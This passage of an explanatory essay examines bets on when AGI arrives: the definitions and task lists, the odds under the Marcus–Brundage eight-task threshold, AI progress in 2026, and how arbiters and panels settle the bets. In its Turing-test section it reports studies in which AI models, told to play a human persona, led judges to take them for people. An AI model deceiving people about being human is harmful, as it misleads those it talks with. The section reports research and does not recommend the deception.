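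The terms of a bet need only the consent of its parties. If Musk had agreed to Marcus's terms, the bet would have been valid without Legg's approval. Musk never replied, and approval from Legg or any other originator could not replace his consent.

Legg's approval is still useful to people following the bet. Marcus and Musk could have stipulated that "AGI" meant a program that beats the world chess champion. The bet would have been valid, but headlines about who had won the AGI bet would have badly misled everyone else. When a knowledgeable outsider accepts a definition, readers have some reason to think the result will bear on the question they care about. Legg was a good choice mainly because he was trying to build what Marcus doubted anyone would build soon. An equally prominent builder who had not coined the term would have been nearly as good a choice.

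### The argument over AGI in 2025 and 2026

Marcus endorsed another definition of AGI in October 2025, in a paper he co-authored with Hendrycks and 31 others, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It measures these abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results.

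The paper uses ten broad abilities from the theory, including reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, each weighted at 10%. A score of 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Because the weights are equal, a system that could never retain anything new could still reach 90%, so the total can be misleading without the ten separate scores.

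This definition differs considerably from what Marcus asked of Musk. By design, it excludes physical skills, and so the task of cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. It also excludes specialised economic know-how, and it compares the machine with one well-educated adult, not with the combined skills of all such adults. In this respect it is closer to the human-level standard for which Marcus had criticised Legg than to Marcus's own hardest tasks of 2022. The paper has 33 authors, so it would be unfair to treat every clause as Marcus's personal opinion, but the same is true of Legg and the papers he co-wrote.

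*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* essay published in February 2026 by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, disagreed with Marcus about whether AGI had arrived. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes its conclusion that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are already generally intelligent, once people make fair comparisons and avoid favouring humans. According to *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), a set of reading notes on the essay, it starts from the assumption that humans have general intelligence, so a test that most humans would fail cannot be a requirement for it. The notes also quote the essay's criticism of sceptics who always predict failure just beyond the latest success, which it calls "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". Legg had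 made much the same complaint in 2023.

In their reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues appealed to the originators, citing Legg and Hutter's 2007 account and a later one by Goertzel. Both accounts support their argument about breadth. Legg and Hutter's measure sums performance over every computable environment, and no fixed set of exams comes close to covering that range.

The reply also argues that matching human behaviour is not enough, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a classic experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including new ones, but this did not show that they reasoned flexibly. In a more recent comparison, language models often rated the reliability of news sources as people did, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident verdicts.

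Legg and Hutter's formula gives this second argument little support, because it counts the reward an agent earns and has no term for how the agent earns it. In their 2026 paper, Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, likewise assess what a system can do and deliberately ignore how it does it. A defender of the argument could answer that inner workings matter because they predict what a system will do in unfamiliar situations, and the formula does count performance there. This version of the argument is stronger, but it treats the mechanism as evidence about general intelligence rather than part of its definition.

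The dispute became much more public in September. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd, which Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. That weekend Huang declared on X that AGI had arrived, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. When he said something similar in March, he was at least responding to a definition that his interviewer, Lex Fridman, had offered.

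According to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester criticised Marcus too, because he had helped to write the 2025 definition but answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage. Forrester thought several of those tasks were closer to superintelligence than to AGI. The criticism is partly fair, because Marcus and Brundage had agreed on the tasks for their own bet, and neither Huang nor OpenAI had consented to them.

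The AGI Society, which runs a long-standing research conference on AGI, examined the claims a week after the release in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It noted that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. By then Brockman was saying he personally thought "we're there". The Society has about as good a claim as any institution to speak for the people who popularised the term, but it wrote that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. It compared Astra with a long list of proposals, from Turing's imitation game to Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks, rather than selecting one definition and applying it.

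One of the strongest results came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without written instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. It also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

The AGI Society also distinguished Astra from a more capable internal OpenAI model that produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Astra only helped to formalise and check the proof, so the discovery could not count as evidence of Astra's own ability. Marcus's terms for Musk had included a similar single-system rule.

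Other critics used the economic definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter. Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance researcher at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that OpenAI's definitions exposed serious flaws in the claims about Astra. Her argument didn't rely on Gubrud, Legg or Goertzel, because OpenAI had published its definition eight years earlier.

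## Turning a definition into a list of tasks

In his open letter to Musk, Marcus replaced his definition of AGI with five things that people could watch a machine attempt. Marcus worded each one as a prediction of failure. In 2029, he predicted, AI would not be able to:

1. watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what drives them;
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text;
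3. work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
4. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, or by talking to a user who is not an expert, without gluing existing libraries together;
5. take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and convert them into a symbolic form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the five tasks. Marcus thought that a system that managed only one or two would not have shown the "general" part of AGI. The rule that a single system must do all three was added only in June 2024. Without it, Musk could have claimed the money with a separate film summariser, coding tool and proof translator. Changing the terms after two years would have been unfair to Musk if he had accepted them, but he never did.

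Marcus had already proposed the film task in The New Yorker in 2014, as the "comprehension challenge". The kitchen task extends an idea from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who wanted to see a machine make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar house.

### Ten tasks for 2027

Marcus and Brundage drew their ten tasks from bets that Marcus had proposed in 2023 and 2024. The tasks involving film, novels, code and proofs had appeared in the letter to Musk. They left out the letter's cooking task, along with every other task that involves physical action, because they did not want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

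| | Task | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Follow a new mainstream film | No reading of reviews; know when to laugh, explain the characters and the twist, and summarise the film without spoilers or inventions |
| 2 | Follow a new mainstream novel | No reading of reviews; answer reliably, beyond the literal text |
| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries | Length and quality of New York Times obituaries; no obvious hallucinations (invented facts presented as real) |
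| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game | Within minutes or hours; also solve original puzzles in the game's world |
| 5 | Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs | No invented cases |
| 6 | Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | As in 2022 |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Fiction and non-fiction; little or no human involvement |
| 8 | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Little or no human involvement |
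| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Little or no human involvement |
| 10 | Convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into checkable symbolic form | Later amended to 20 successes on 20 papers |

Marcus and Brundage described four of the tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most proficient humans can do. If these groups follow the order of the list, the ordinary tasks are those involving films, novels, biographies and video games. Marcus and Brundage later clarified the biography task by adding a comparison with the New York Times, which makes it an odd fit for that group because few ordinary adults could write an obituary the paper would print.

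A task counts if it is technically feasible by the end of 2027 at a modest cost, which the two men put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. Nobody needs to have built a system for it. This protects Brundage from losing just because no company expected to profit from automating obituaries, but it also means that somebody may have to run the trials. At the full allowance, ten trials would cost $10 million and take one person about two years, to settle a bet whose larger stake is $20,000. Unless researchers run similar trials for their own reasons, the judges will have to estimate what a system could have done.

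The bet is less strict than the revised Musk challenge about how many systems can be used. Ten completely separate systems would not qualify, but some tailoring to each task is allowed, since nobody expects a person to write a great screenplay without ever having seen a film. A company that adapted one large model in ten ways would presumably qualify. Marcus and Brundage ruled out a "completely bespoke system designed for a single task", but they did not specify when a heavily adapted model counts as a new one.

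### What the tasks keep of the definition

The two lists preserve the four qualities in Marcus's definition (generality, flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability) unevenly.

The five tasks of 2022 range from cooking to mathematics, but Musk needed only three, and the film and novel tasks test nearly the same ability. A system that understood stories and wrote good code would have been enough. The ten tasks in Brundage's bet are more alike. Four are writing tasks, two test understanding of stories, and none requires a body. Brundage needs eight, though, so he can't win with the six language tasks alone.

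Both lists do less well on flexibility. Words such as "arbitrary" and "previously unseen" prevent a system from relying on memorised answers, but a system can follow a new film using skills it already has. Morris and colleagues thought "flexible" implied picking up new skills quickly. Only the video-game task requires this, and Brundage can win even if no system completes that task.

Resourcefulness nearly disappears from the list. Cooking in a stranger's kitchen was a good test of it, because the cook has to improvise when there is no whisk. The puzzles in the video-game task still require some resourcefulness. The condition of little or no human involvement arguably does too, because a system that has to write a book alone must solve its own problems.

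The ten tasks are stronger on reliability. In 2022 Marcus relied mostly on the words "accurately" and "reliably". With Brundage he added specific bans on inventing plot details, facts and legal cases, the errors he most often complains about.

The biggest change is in the comparison with humans. Almost everyone has general intelligence without being able to write a Pulitzer-calibre book. Commenters on Marcus and Brundage's post immediately objected to this. One thought that success on the three prize tasks would verge on superintelligence, and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal. The objection seems right to the extent that a system could be AGI without completing eight of the ten tasks. If the final count is seven, Marcus wins, even though AGI by his own 2022 definition might have arrived.

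It is also unclear whether completing eight of the ten tasks would be enough to show general intelligence. Marcus and Brundage agreed that it would be strong evidence of generality. But in February 2026, Quattrociocchi and colleagues, including Marcus, wrote that performance on tasks, however impressive, is "not sufficient evidence of general intelligence". They also contrasted the original meaning of AGI with success on a curated set of tasks, which fairly describes the ten in the bet. Evidence can be strong without being sufficient, so Marcus could lose the bet and still deny that AGI exists without contradicting himself.

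### What a threshold of eight does

Three of the ten tasks require prize-winning quality: the books, the screenplays and the scientific discoveries. Brundage needs eight tasks to win, so AI must do at least one of these three even if it does the other seven.

For illustration, suppose that each of the seven other tasks has a 90% chance of success by the end of 2027, that each prestige task has a 20% chance, and that the tasks are independent, so that success on one tells us nothing about the rest. The chance that all seven succeed is 0.9⁷, or 47.8%. The chance that at least one prestige task succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. Brundage can reach eight in three ways:

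- all seven and at least one prestige task: 0.478 × 0.488 = 23.3%
- six of the seven and at least two prestige tasks: 0.372 × 0.104 = 3.9%
- five of the seven and all three prestige tasks: 0.124 × 0.008 = 0.1%

These add up to about 27%. If the threshold were seven, the same calculation would give about 67%. The expected number of successes is 6.9, so raising the threshold from seven to eight changes Brundage from the favourite to a clear underdog.

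Brundage's chance of winning depends most on the prestige tasks. It would rise only to 49% if the other seven tasks became certain, but to 62% if those seven stayed at 90% each and each prestige task rose to 50%.

Assuming the tasks are independent is unrealistic, because similar models would attempt most of them. A technique that stopped models inventing facts, for example, would help with both biographies and legal briefs. This correlation can help or hurt Brundage, depending on which tasks it links. In the table below, each task still has a 90% or 20% chance of success, but some tasks are correlated as strongly as those chances allow.

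| Tasks that are linked | Chance of at least 8 | Chance of at least 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27% | 67% |
| The seven other tasks | 44% | 90% |
| The three prestige tasks | 19% | 58% |
| All ten | 20% | 90% |

Brundage needs all or nearly all of the seven, so it helps him if they succeed or fail together. He may need only one prestige task, so three separate chances of getting one help him more than a single chance of getting all three. When all ten tasks are linked, the three prestige tasks succeed together 20% of the time, and the other seven always succeed whenever the prestige tasks do.

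Real correlations are weaker than this. Suppose instead that AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. In the fast case, the chances are 99% for each of the seven and 38% for each prestige task. In the slow case, they are 81% and 2%. The averages are still 90% and 20%, but Brundage now has a 37% chance of reaching eight and a 62% chance of reaching seven. A shared cause makes very high and very low counts more likely, which tends to help whoever needs an unusually good result.

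The 2022 threshold was much easier for the optimist to meet. Musk could have won with the film, the novel and any one of the other three tasks. Forecasters seem to have taken this into account. According to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, in early 2025 they gave AI a 96% chance of achieving more than two of Marcus's proposed tasks before 2030, but gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning his bet. The two extra years explain part of that gap, but the forecasters already put the novel at 99% and the proofs at 90%, so the prestige tasks probably explain much of the rest.

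### Problems in the wording

A task that seems clear to its writers can still be open to several readings when someone has to mark it. The novel and code tasks use the word "reliably" without a number. One commenter pointed out that the bet has no rule about repetition, so a single lucky legal brief without an invented case might count. Suppose a system invents a case in four briefs out of ten. Its chance of passing is 60% if it writes only one brief, 0.6% if it must write ten clean briefs in a row, and 99.99% if it needs just one clean brief in ten attempts. A law firm would want ten in a row, but Marcus and Brundage didn't specify which test applies.

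"Bug-free" is harder still to check. Testing can rarely show that 10,000 lines of code have no bugs left. The terms also don't specify whether a system may test and repair its work before handing it over, as any human programmer would. Another commenter thought the number of lines was a poor guide to difficulty, because a compiler is far harder to write than a copy of a newsletter website, and the same logic takes many more lines in some programming languages than in others. He could not see how to fix this without making the task too specific, and it isn't clear that it can be done.

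"Calibre" has a different problem, because prize committees compare each year's entries with one another rather than against a fixed standard. A commenter proposed giving judges unfamiliar books, some by AI and some by human prizewinners, and passing the AI if its book ended up among the winners. This is a sensible test for the books and screenplays if somebody can find judges who know good books but haven't read the ones that won. It would not work for scientific discoveries, whose importance may take years to become clear.

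Even the film task is open to dispute. A commenter asked what a machine should say when a film is ambiguous, for example about whether the killer in *No Country for Old Men* murders the hero's wife. Marcus replied that, as a judge, he would accept "hard to say" followed by the considerations on each side, and would call that a great answer. It would have failed with another reader, who argued that the film makes the murder clear, because the killer checks the soles of his shoes as he leaves, and that an AI that missed this was certainly not AGI.

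The proof task is the only one with a sample size. The original version specified only "arbitrary" proofs, and the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. A published proof often relies on earlier papers that nobody has formalised (rewritten so that a computer can check every step), so a system might have had to formalise a large part of a field before it could start on the paper it was given. After Litt discussed this with Ernest Davis, who had framed the task, the bettors added the sample size.

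Under the amendment, judges should use only papers whose proofs rely on theorems and definitions already in libraries of formal mathematics, or papers that connect to those libraries through no more than N pages of further reading. Marcus and Brundage left N to be announced. The system must succeed on 20 out of 20 such papers, from different areas of mathematics.

The two men called this a softening, and it does make each paper easier, but a perfect score is still hard to get. If results on the papers are independent, a system with a 95% chance of formalising each one correctly has only a 36% chance of getting all twenty right, and one with a 99% chance on each has an 82% chance. It needs about 96.6% per paper for an even chance. One of the twenty papers might also contain a mistake, and the system would then have to repair the proof or fail because of that mistake.

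### How the tasks stood in 2026

Neither bettor has published a full scorecard. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of AI forecasts, records that Marcus predicted at the start that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) wrote on 2 September that the number solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He did not judge the tasks individually, but he mentioned that machines still make things up and that the best human writers still do things AI can't. No score from Brundage in 2026 has turned up.

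Marcus wrote that before 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisation that develops Lean and the one behind its main mathematical library certified a day later that both the statement and the proof were correct.

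This is much better evidence than a company's own benchmark. The Lean checker has a small core that tests each logical step, and programmers have written versions of that core in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* also explains that Lean works by strict rules, while a model such as Claude uses statistical methods, so the check does not depend on the model's own methods. The remaining danger is that the code might prove something slightly different from the Riemann Hypothesis, so it matters that the groups certified the statement too.

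The result is impressive but doesn't quite match the proof task in the bet, which is to turn readable proofs into formal ones and requires twenty successes on papers from different fields. Alpöge and Claude found an argument and formalised it, rather than starting from a published paper. An attempt to write it out for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Still, a system that can help to formalise an argument of this size probably isn't far from managing ordinary papers. Anthropic later used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to *AI #196*, one of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletters on AI.

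It is harder to decide whether the proof counts as a scientific discovery under task 9. There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, so a strict judge could exclude the whole subject. The requirement of little or no human involvement is a more serious obstacle. In the announcement, which Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes, Alpöge wrote that he had set up the combination of two ideas and "guided us to the right situation", after which Claude far outpaced him. The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz told the New York Times that he thought Alpöge had clearly played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore. He compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in remarks reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Independent groups checked the proof, but the account of who did what comes mainly from Alpöge, who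 works for the company that makes Claude.

Mathematicians also disagreed about the quality of the work. James Maynard, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, thought it could rank among the greatest results in the subject once people understood it. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objected that mathematics is about asking why, and that this proof "doesn't answer it at all". A prize committee would not settle the matter in time for the judge. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the hypothesis, but International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reported that it requires publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years. The institute could not pay before late 2028, almost a year after the bet ends.

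The Riemann proof was one of several successes in mathematics. In October OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in the field, using an average of three hours of computing per question, according to Zvi in *AI #189*. That computing presumably cost far less than the bet's limit of $1 million. The case is weaker outside mathematics. Zvi reported in *AI #191* the same month that 58% of Anthropic's staff expected Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027. Zvi thought the figure should have been over 95%, but the staff were still treating such a discovery as a future event.

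Most of the evidence on code comes from developers' claims. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported that in January Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. According to Zvi's *AI #190*, by October the amount of code was growing exponentially, and a small team had built the company a replacement for GitHub, the standard platform for storing code, in five months. These claims are about how much code AI writes for professional engineers, and they don't show that a non-expert could describe a program and get 10,000 lines without a bug.

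Independent research gives some reason for caution. A study summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) found that coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review all of it. That review would matter much less if the code were reliably free of bugs. The best example of AI-written code that outsiders have checked from end to end may be the Riemann proof, but an expert steered it, and the target was a precise theorem rather than a customer's description of what he wanted.

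There is better independent evidence for the video game task. GPT-6 Astra scored almost perfectly on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, which are similar to what Marcus and Brundage had in mind. It scored much lower with the standard software, but the bet allows some tailoring, so a judge could accept the higher score. However, ARC Prize built these puzzles as a test, and "almost any new video game" would include long commercial games that demand quick reactions. Astra has probably passed the part of the task about original puzzles, but it is less certain whether it has passed the rest.

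AI looks furthest from success in literature. Zvi, who is generally impressed by the new models, wrote in November that they remain "remarkably bad" at writing. This is one critic's opinion, not a blind test, but Marcus shares it. The prestige tasks may also be only loosely linked. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raised the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond fields such as mathematics and code. AI might then solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. In that case, it could complete the discovery task and still fail at the books and screenplays.

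No known independent trial has tested the tasks involving films, novels, biographies and legal briefs under the bet's conditions. In early 2025, forecasters already thought AI would almost certainly be able to answer questions about a novel by 2030, and it would be surprising if current systems could not usually do so. It is unclear whether usually succeeding would be enough to meet the bet's conditions.

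Marcus's "approximately zero" is defensible as a count of tasks that somebody has tested and passed exactly as written. But the judges will have to decide what is technically feasible, and as an estimate of that it now looks too low, at least for formalising proofs and perhaps for video games. That doesn't make Brundage the favourite, because if the books and screenplays stay out of reach, he needs all eight other tasks, including the bug-free code, the twenty perfect proofs and a discovery made almost without human help. Even if the discovery were certain and each of the other seven had an independent 90% chance, he would have only a 48% chance of getting all eight.

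## Who decides the winner

Someone with the authority to settle the bet has to decide which tasks a machine has completed, because no statistics office measures whether it can follow a film or write a good book. Marcus and Brundage will rely on a panel. Other people betting on AGI have chosen a single arbiter, a formal test or, less deliberately, the moderators of a website. Microsoft and OpenAI had the same problem in a contract, with far more money at risk.

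### The Marcus–Brundage panel

The judges will start with little more than the joint post, which contains ten task descriptions, a threshold, a cost limit and a few sentences about what the bettors intended. Neither Marcus nor Brundage has to submit evidence, so the judges must find it themselves. The two men gave them "broad discretion" to consult anyone they like and take months to decide. The judges may count a task as feasible even if no system has attempted it. They may also assess how general the successful systems are, though it isn't clear what should happen if AI completes eight tasks and the judges think the systems are too narrow.

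This freedom lets the panel fill gaps in the wording. The judges can decide, for example, that one lucky legal brief isn't enough, or that a system may test its own code before handing it over. Timing is a harder problem. The panel has to judge what was feasible at the end of 2027, but if it takes months, it will decide in 2028. Newer models will be available by then, and companies may have withdrawn some of the old ones, so a judge who tries out a novel on the latest model will be testing the wrong system.

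The appointment of the panel is a bigger weakness. Marcus and Brundage agreed to choose the judges together, but they had named nobody in their post by June 2026, and no later announcement has turned up. They also didn't settle how many judges there will be, whether a majority is enough, or who appoints them if the two men can't agree. The last gap becomes more serious with time. Neither man knows yet exactly which tasks will be in dispute. In 2028 Brundage might need only the screenplay to reach eight. Both men would then know what each candidate had written about AI screenplays, and either could veto anyone likely to vote against him.

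Both bettors seem to be acting in good faith, so they will probably find someone to decide the winner. But their terms give them no way to resolve the bet if they don't.

### One trusted arbiter

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, bet with Self-Embedded Agent, a user of the forum LessWrong, on whether AGI would arrive by 2030. They agreed that one person, the AI researcher Ramana Kumar, would decide who won.

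Self-Embedded Agent paid Kokotajlo $1,000 at the start. If there is no AGI in 2030, Kokotajlo will pay back $1,100, adjusted for inflation; otherwise he keeps the money. Hanson worried that people who expect AI to make everyone rich have no reason to bet on it. Paying in advance addresses this because Kokotajlo can spend his winnings before AGI arrives.

Kumar's task is to say, on "6/7/2030", whether he agrees that "there is convincing evidence that there is an operational Artificial General Intelligence". Self-Embedded Agent also wrote him a list of requirements. An AGI should be able to:

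- equal or outperform any human in virtually all relevant domains, at least in theory, so that the lack of a robot body need not count against it;
- turn vague instructions into tasks and carry them out, if a human could;
- solve difficult open problems in mathematics that resemble nothing in its training data;
- withstand hostile questioning better than humans do, including questioning in the style of Gary Marcus;
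- match or beat humans at reasoning about causes and about what would have happened otherwise.

The first requirement is much stricter than Legg's comparison with a typical person. But Kumar doesn't have to apply the list mechanically, because its final item describes the list as incomplete and "a moving goalpost", which Kumar, not Self-Embedded Agent, will set. Unlike Marcus and Legg, Kokotajlo and Self-Embedded Agent expected the criteria to change and agreed on who could change them.

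Self-Embedded Agent wanted this flexibility because a list of benchmarks could have given Kokotajlo the win for something that Self-Embedded Agent did not regard as AGI. Self-Embedded Agent expected systems to soon beat people at almost every clearly defined task with plenty of data, mostly because developers were making the systems larger. Kumar can consider how a system handles vague problems with little data, even if nobody has devised a test for that.

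A single arbiter can't deadlock, which is an advantage over a panel. But he can fall ill, lose touch with the field, or take a job that gives him an interest in the answer. The bettors named no substitute and promised only to renegotiate in good faith if something unforeseen happened. Other people have little basis for predicting his decision unless they know what he thinks about AGI.

The phrase "convincing evidence" favours Self-Embedded Agent. If a company has built AGI in secret, or if Kumar is unsure, he can't agree with the statement and Kokotajlo has to pay. The date is a smaller problem. An American would read 6/7/2030 as 7 June and a European as 6 July, while the payment terms refer only to 2030. If AGI arrived that October, Kokotajlo could cite the payment terms and Self-Embedded Agent could cite the date. Kumar could presumably resolve this quickly, but the bettors could have prevented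 it by writing out the month.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor test

Kurzweil and Kapor left much less to anyone's discretion. Their judges only have to decide which candidates are human, not what intelligence is.

Under the rules that Kurzweil drew up in consultation with Kapor, a committee of three will choose the judges. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or send someone in their place, and those two members choose the third. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation appoints someone to represent a middle position. If a bettor is unavailable, the Foundation fills his seat with someone who will represent the views in the essay he wrote for the bet. This is a sensible precaution, since both men will be around eighty in 2029. The bet between Marcus and Brundage has no similar provision.

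The committee writes the detailed procedures, mainly to prevent cheating. It picks the three judges and the three "foils", the humans who compete with the computer. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation. Everyone may lie about their life history, since the computer will have to. Kurzweil or a committee member can also call for a session before 2029 if they raise the money, but the Foundation doesn't have to run more than two sessions before the final one. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes in any session before the end of 2029.

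The rules require a session to include at least three trials, each with its own interviews and votes, but they don't specify how many trials the computer has to pass.

Suppose a computer imitates people so well that the judges can't tell the difference. Each judge ranks the four candidates at random and calls the lowest one a machine. The computer fails a trial if at least two of the humans have a higher median rank. Counting the equally likely rankings shows that this happens 7 times in 16, so even a perfect imitator has only a 9/16, or 56%, chance of passing one trial. If the trials are independent, its chances in a session of three are:

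- at least one pass: 1 − (7/16)³ = 92%
- at least two passes: 3 × (9/16)² × (7/16) + (9/16)³ = 59%
- three passes: (9/16)³ = 18%

The committee could therefore make Kurzweil a strong favourite or a clear underdog by choosing the number of passes required, even if the machine were indistinguishable from a person. The number would be much easier to settle before anyone knows how good the computer in 2029 will be.

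### Why the five-minute tests don't settle the bet

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have already announced that AI has passed the Turing test. They first released their results in 2025. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports that three AI systems had pass rates of at least 50%. Their test differs from the one in the bet in almost every detail.

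| | Kurzweil–Kapor bet | Jones and Bergen's main experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Two hours with each candidate | Five minutes with both candidates at once |
| Candidates | One computer and three humans | One computer and one human |
| Judges | Three people the committee selects | Students and users of an online survey site |
| Question | Is each candidate human, and how human does each seem? | Which of the two is human? |
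| Pass | At least two judges fooled, and a sufficient median rank | Judges choose the computer at least half the time |

*Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that judges in five-minute tests took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when Jones and Bergen told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang, and 36% of the time without that character. Meta's LLaMa 3.1 scored 56% with its character and 38% without it. Jones and Bergen then ran fifteen-minute tests with 205 new participants. GPT-5 scored 59% and LLaMa again scored 56%, so the extra ten minutes evidently didn't help people catch LLaMa.

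The result of a two-hour test is harder to predict. Kapor argued on Long Bets that a machine without human experiences could not fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it". Most of Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk, asking about people's days, opinions and feelings, and they tended to think a candidate was human if it made spelling mistakes or didn't know something. A trader on Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet play money, pointed out that judges who pick the machine as the human 73% of the time would do better by tossing a coin. An expert with two hours could set traps, return to earlier answers and look for contradictions. The experiments are good evidence that AI can pass for human in a short chat, but they are a weak test of Kapor's claim.

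*Who are you?* (2026), a paper on AI imitations of particular people, explains that Turing mentioned five-minute conversations only when predicting how machines would do around the year 2000. His criterion was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often with a machine as when a man pretended to be a woman, so people who sometimes treat five minutes as his standard are mistaken. Neither the five-minute format nor Kurzweil and Kapor's is the official Turing test, but theirs applies to their bet because they agreed to it.

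Kurzweil himself has been strict about this. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman made headlines for passing a Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil stood to gain from a pass, but he found the chatbot lacking and published a transcript of his conversation with it. He expected a long period of dubious claims, and later wrote of an "era of premature announcements".

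Kurzweil could also lose under the rules for reasons that have little to do with AI's capabilities. Manifold's *AGI When?* market uses the bet as one of its models. A trader argued in its comments that no company would train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test demands, so Kurzweil should lose "by the letter", however intelligent the machines are. Jones and Bergen's results weaken this argument, since ordinary models needed only a written instruction to lie for fifteen minutes, but someone would still have to prepare a computer for two-hour interviews. The trader suggested that one of the bettors might concede.

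Otherwise they would have to amend the rules, for example on the grounds that they are unfair or infeasible. While both men are available, both must agree to any change, so the likely loser can refuse. The committee can amend the rules only if one of the men is unavailable.

### The markets whose creator left

On Manifold, anyone can write a question for others to trade on, and the author normally decides the outcome. A user called RemNi created a long series of markets on whether AGI would arrive before a given year, including *Will we get AGI before 2026?*. After people had traded on them, RemNi deleted the account and was no longer there to explain what the questions meant.

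The moderators had only a short description to work from, and it gave no test for any of its conditions. Someone had to create the system and publicly announce it before the deadline. The system had to learn quickly and from experience, and in theory be able to perform any intellectual task that a human can.

A moderator with the username dreev collected the possible definitions. One was a long Turing test with AI experts as judges and scientists as foils. Another was the "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could join a company and do a remote employee's job. Dreev disclosed that he was betting heavily against AGI in these markets and expected the remote-worker definition to be harder to satisfy. He leaned towards the Turing test, he said half-jokingly, so that nobody could accuse him of bias. He had also written his own AGI market, which he described as an honest attempt at the best definition.

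The disclosure deserves credit, but the reason was bad. Traders had bet on what they thought RemNi meant, and a moderator is no more likely to find that meaning by choosing the definition that hurts him than by choosing the one that helps him. Anyone else who had bet against AGI would also lose because he wanted to look fair.

Several traders had done that because they assumed no Turing test could trigger a "yes". One thought such tests would become useless as AI improved, because judges would know so much about AI's weaknesses that many humans would fail too. Another argued that the remote-worker definition was too weak, since an AI might replace a programmer on one project without being able to learn quickly. A third asked why the moderators wanted to change clear criteria. Dreev answered that they only wanted to define phrases such as "learns quickly". That is a fair description, but the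 definition of a vague phrase can decide who wins.

He suggested making RemNi's markets mirror *AGI When?*, which was more prominent on the site. The criteria for *AGI When?* were "still in draft form", and for details it referred people to Kurzweil and Kapor's bet and a similar question on Metaculus. Bets made on RemNi's description would then have depended on those draft criteria, which relied partly on a committee that doesn't yet exist.

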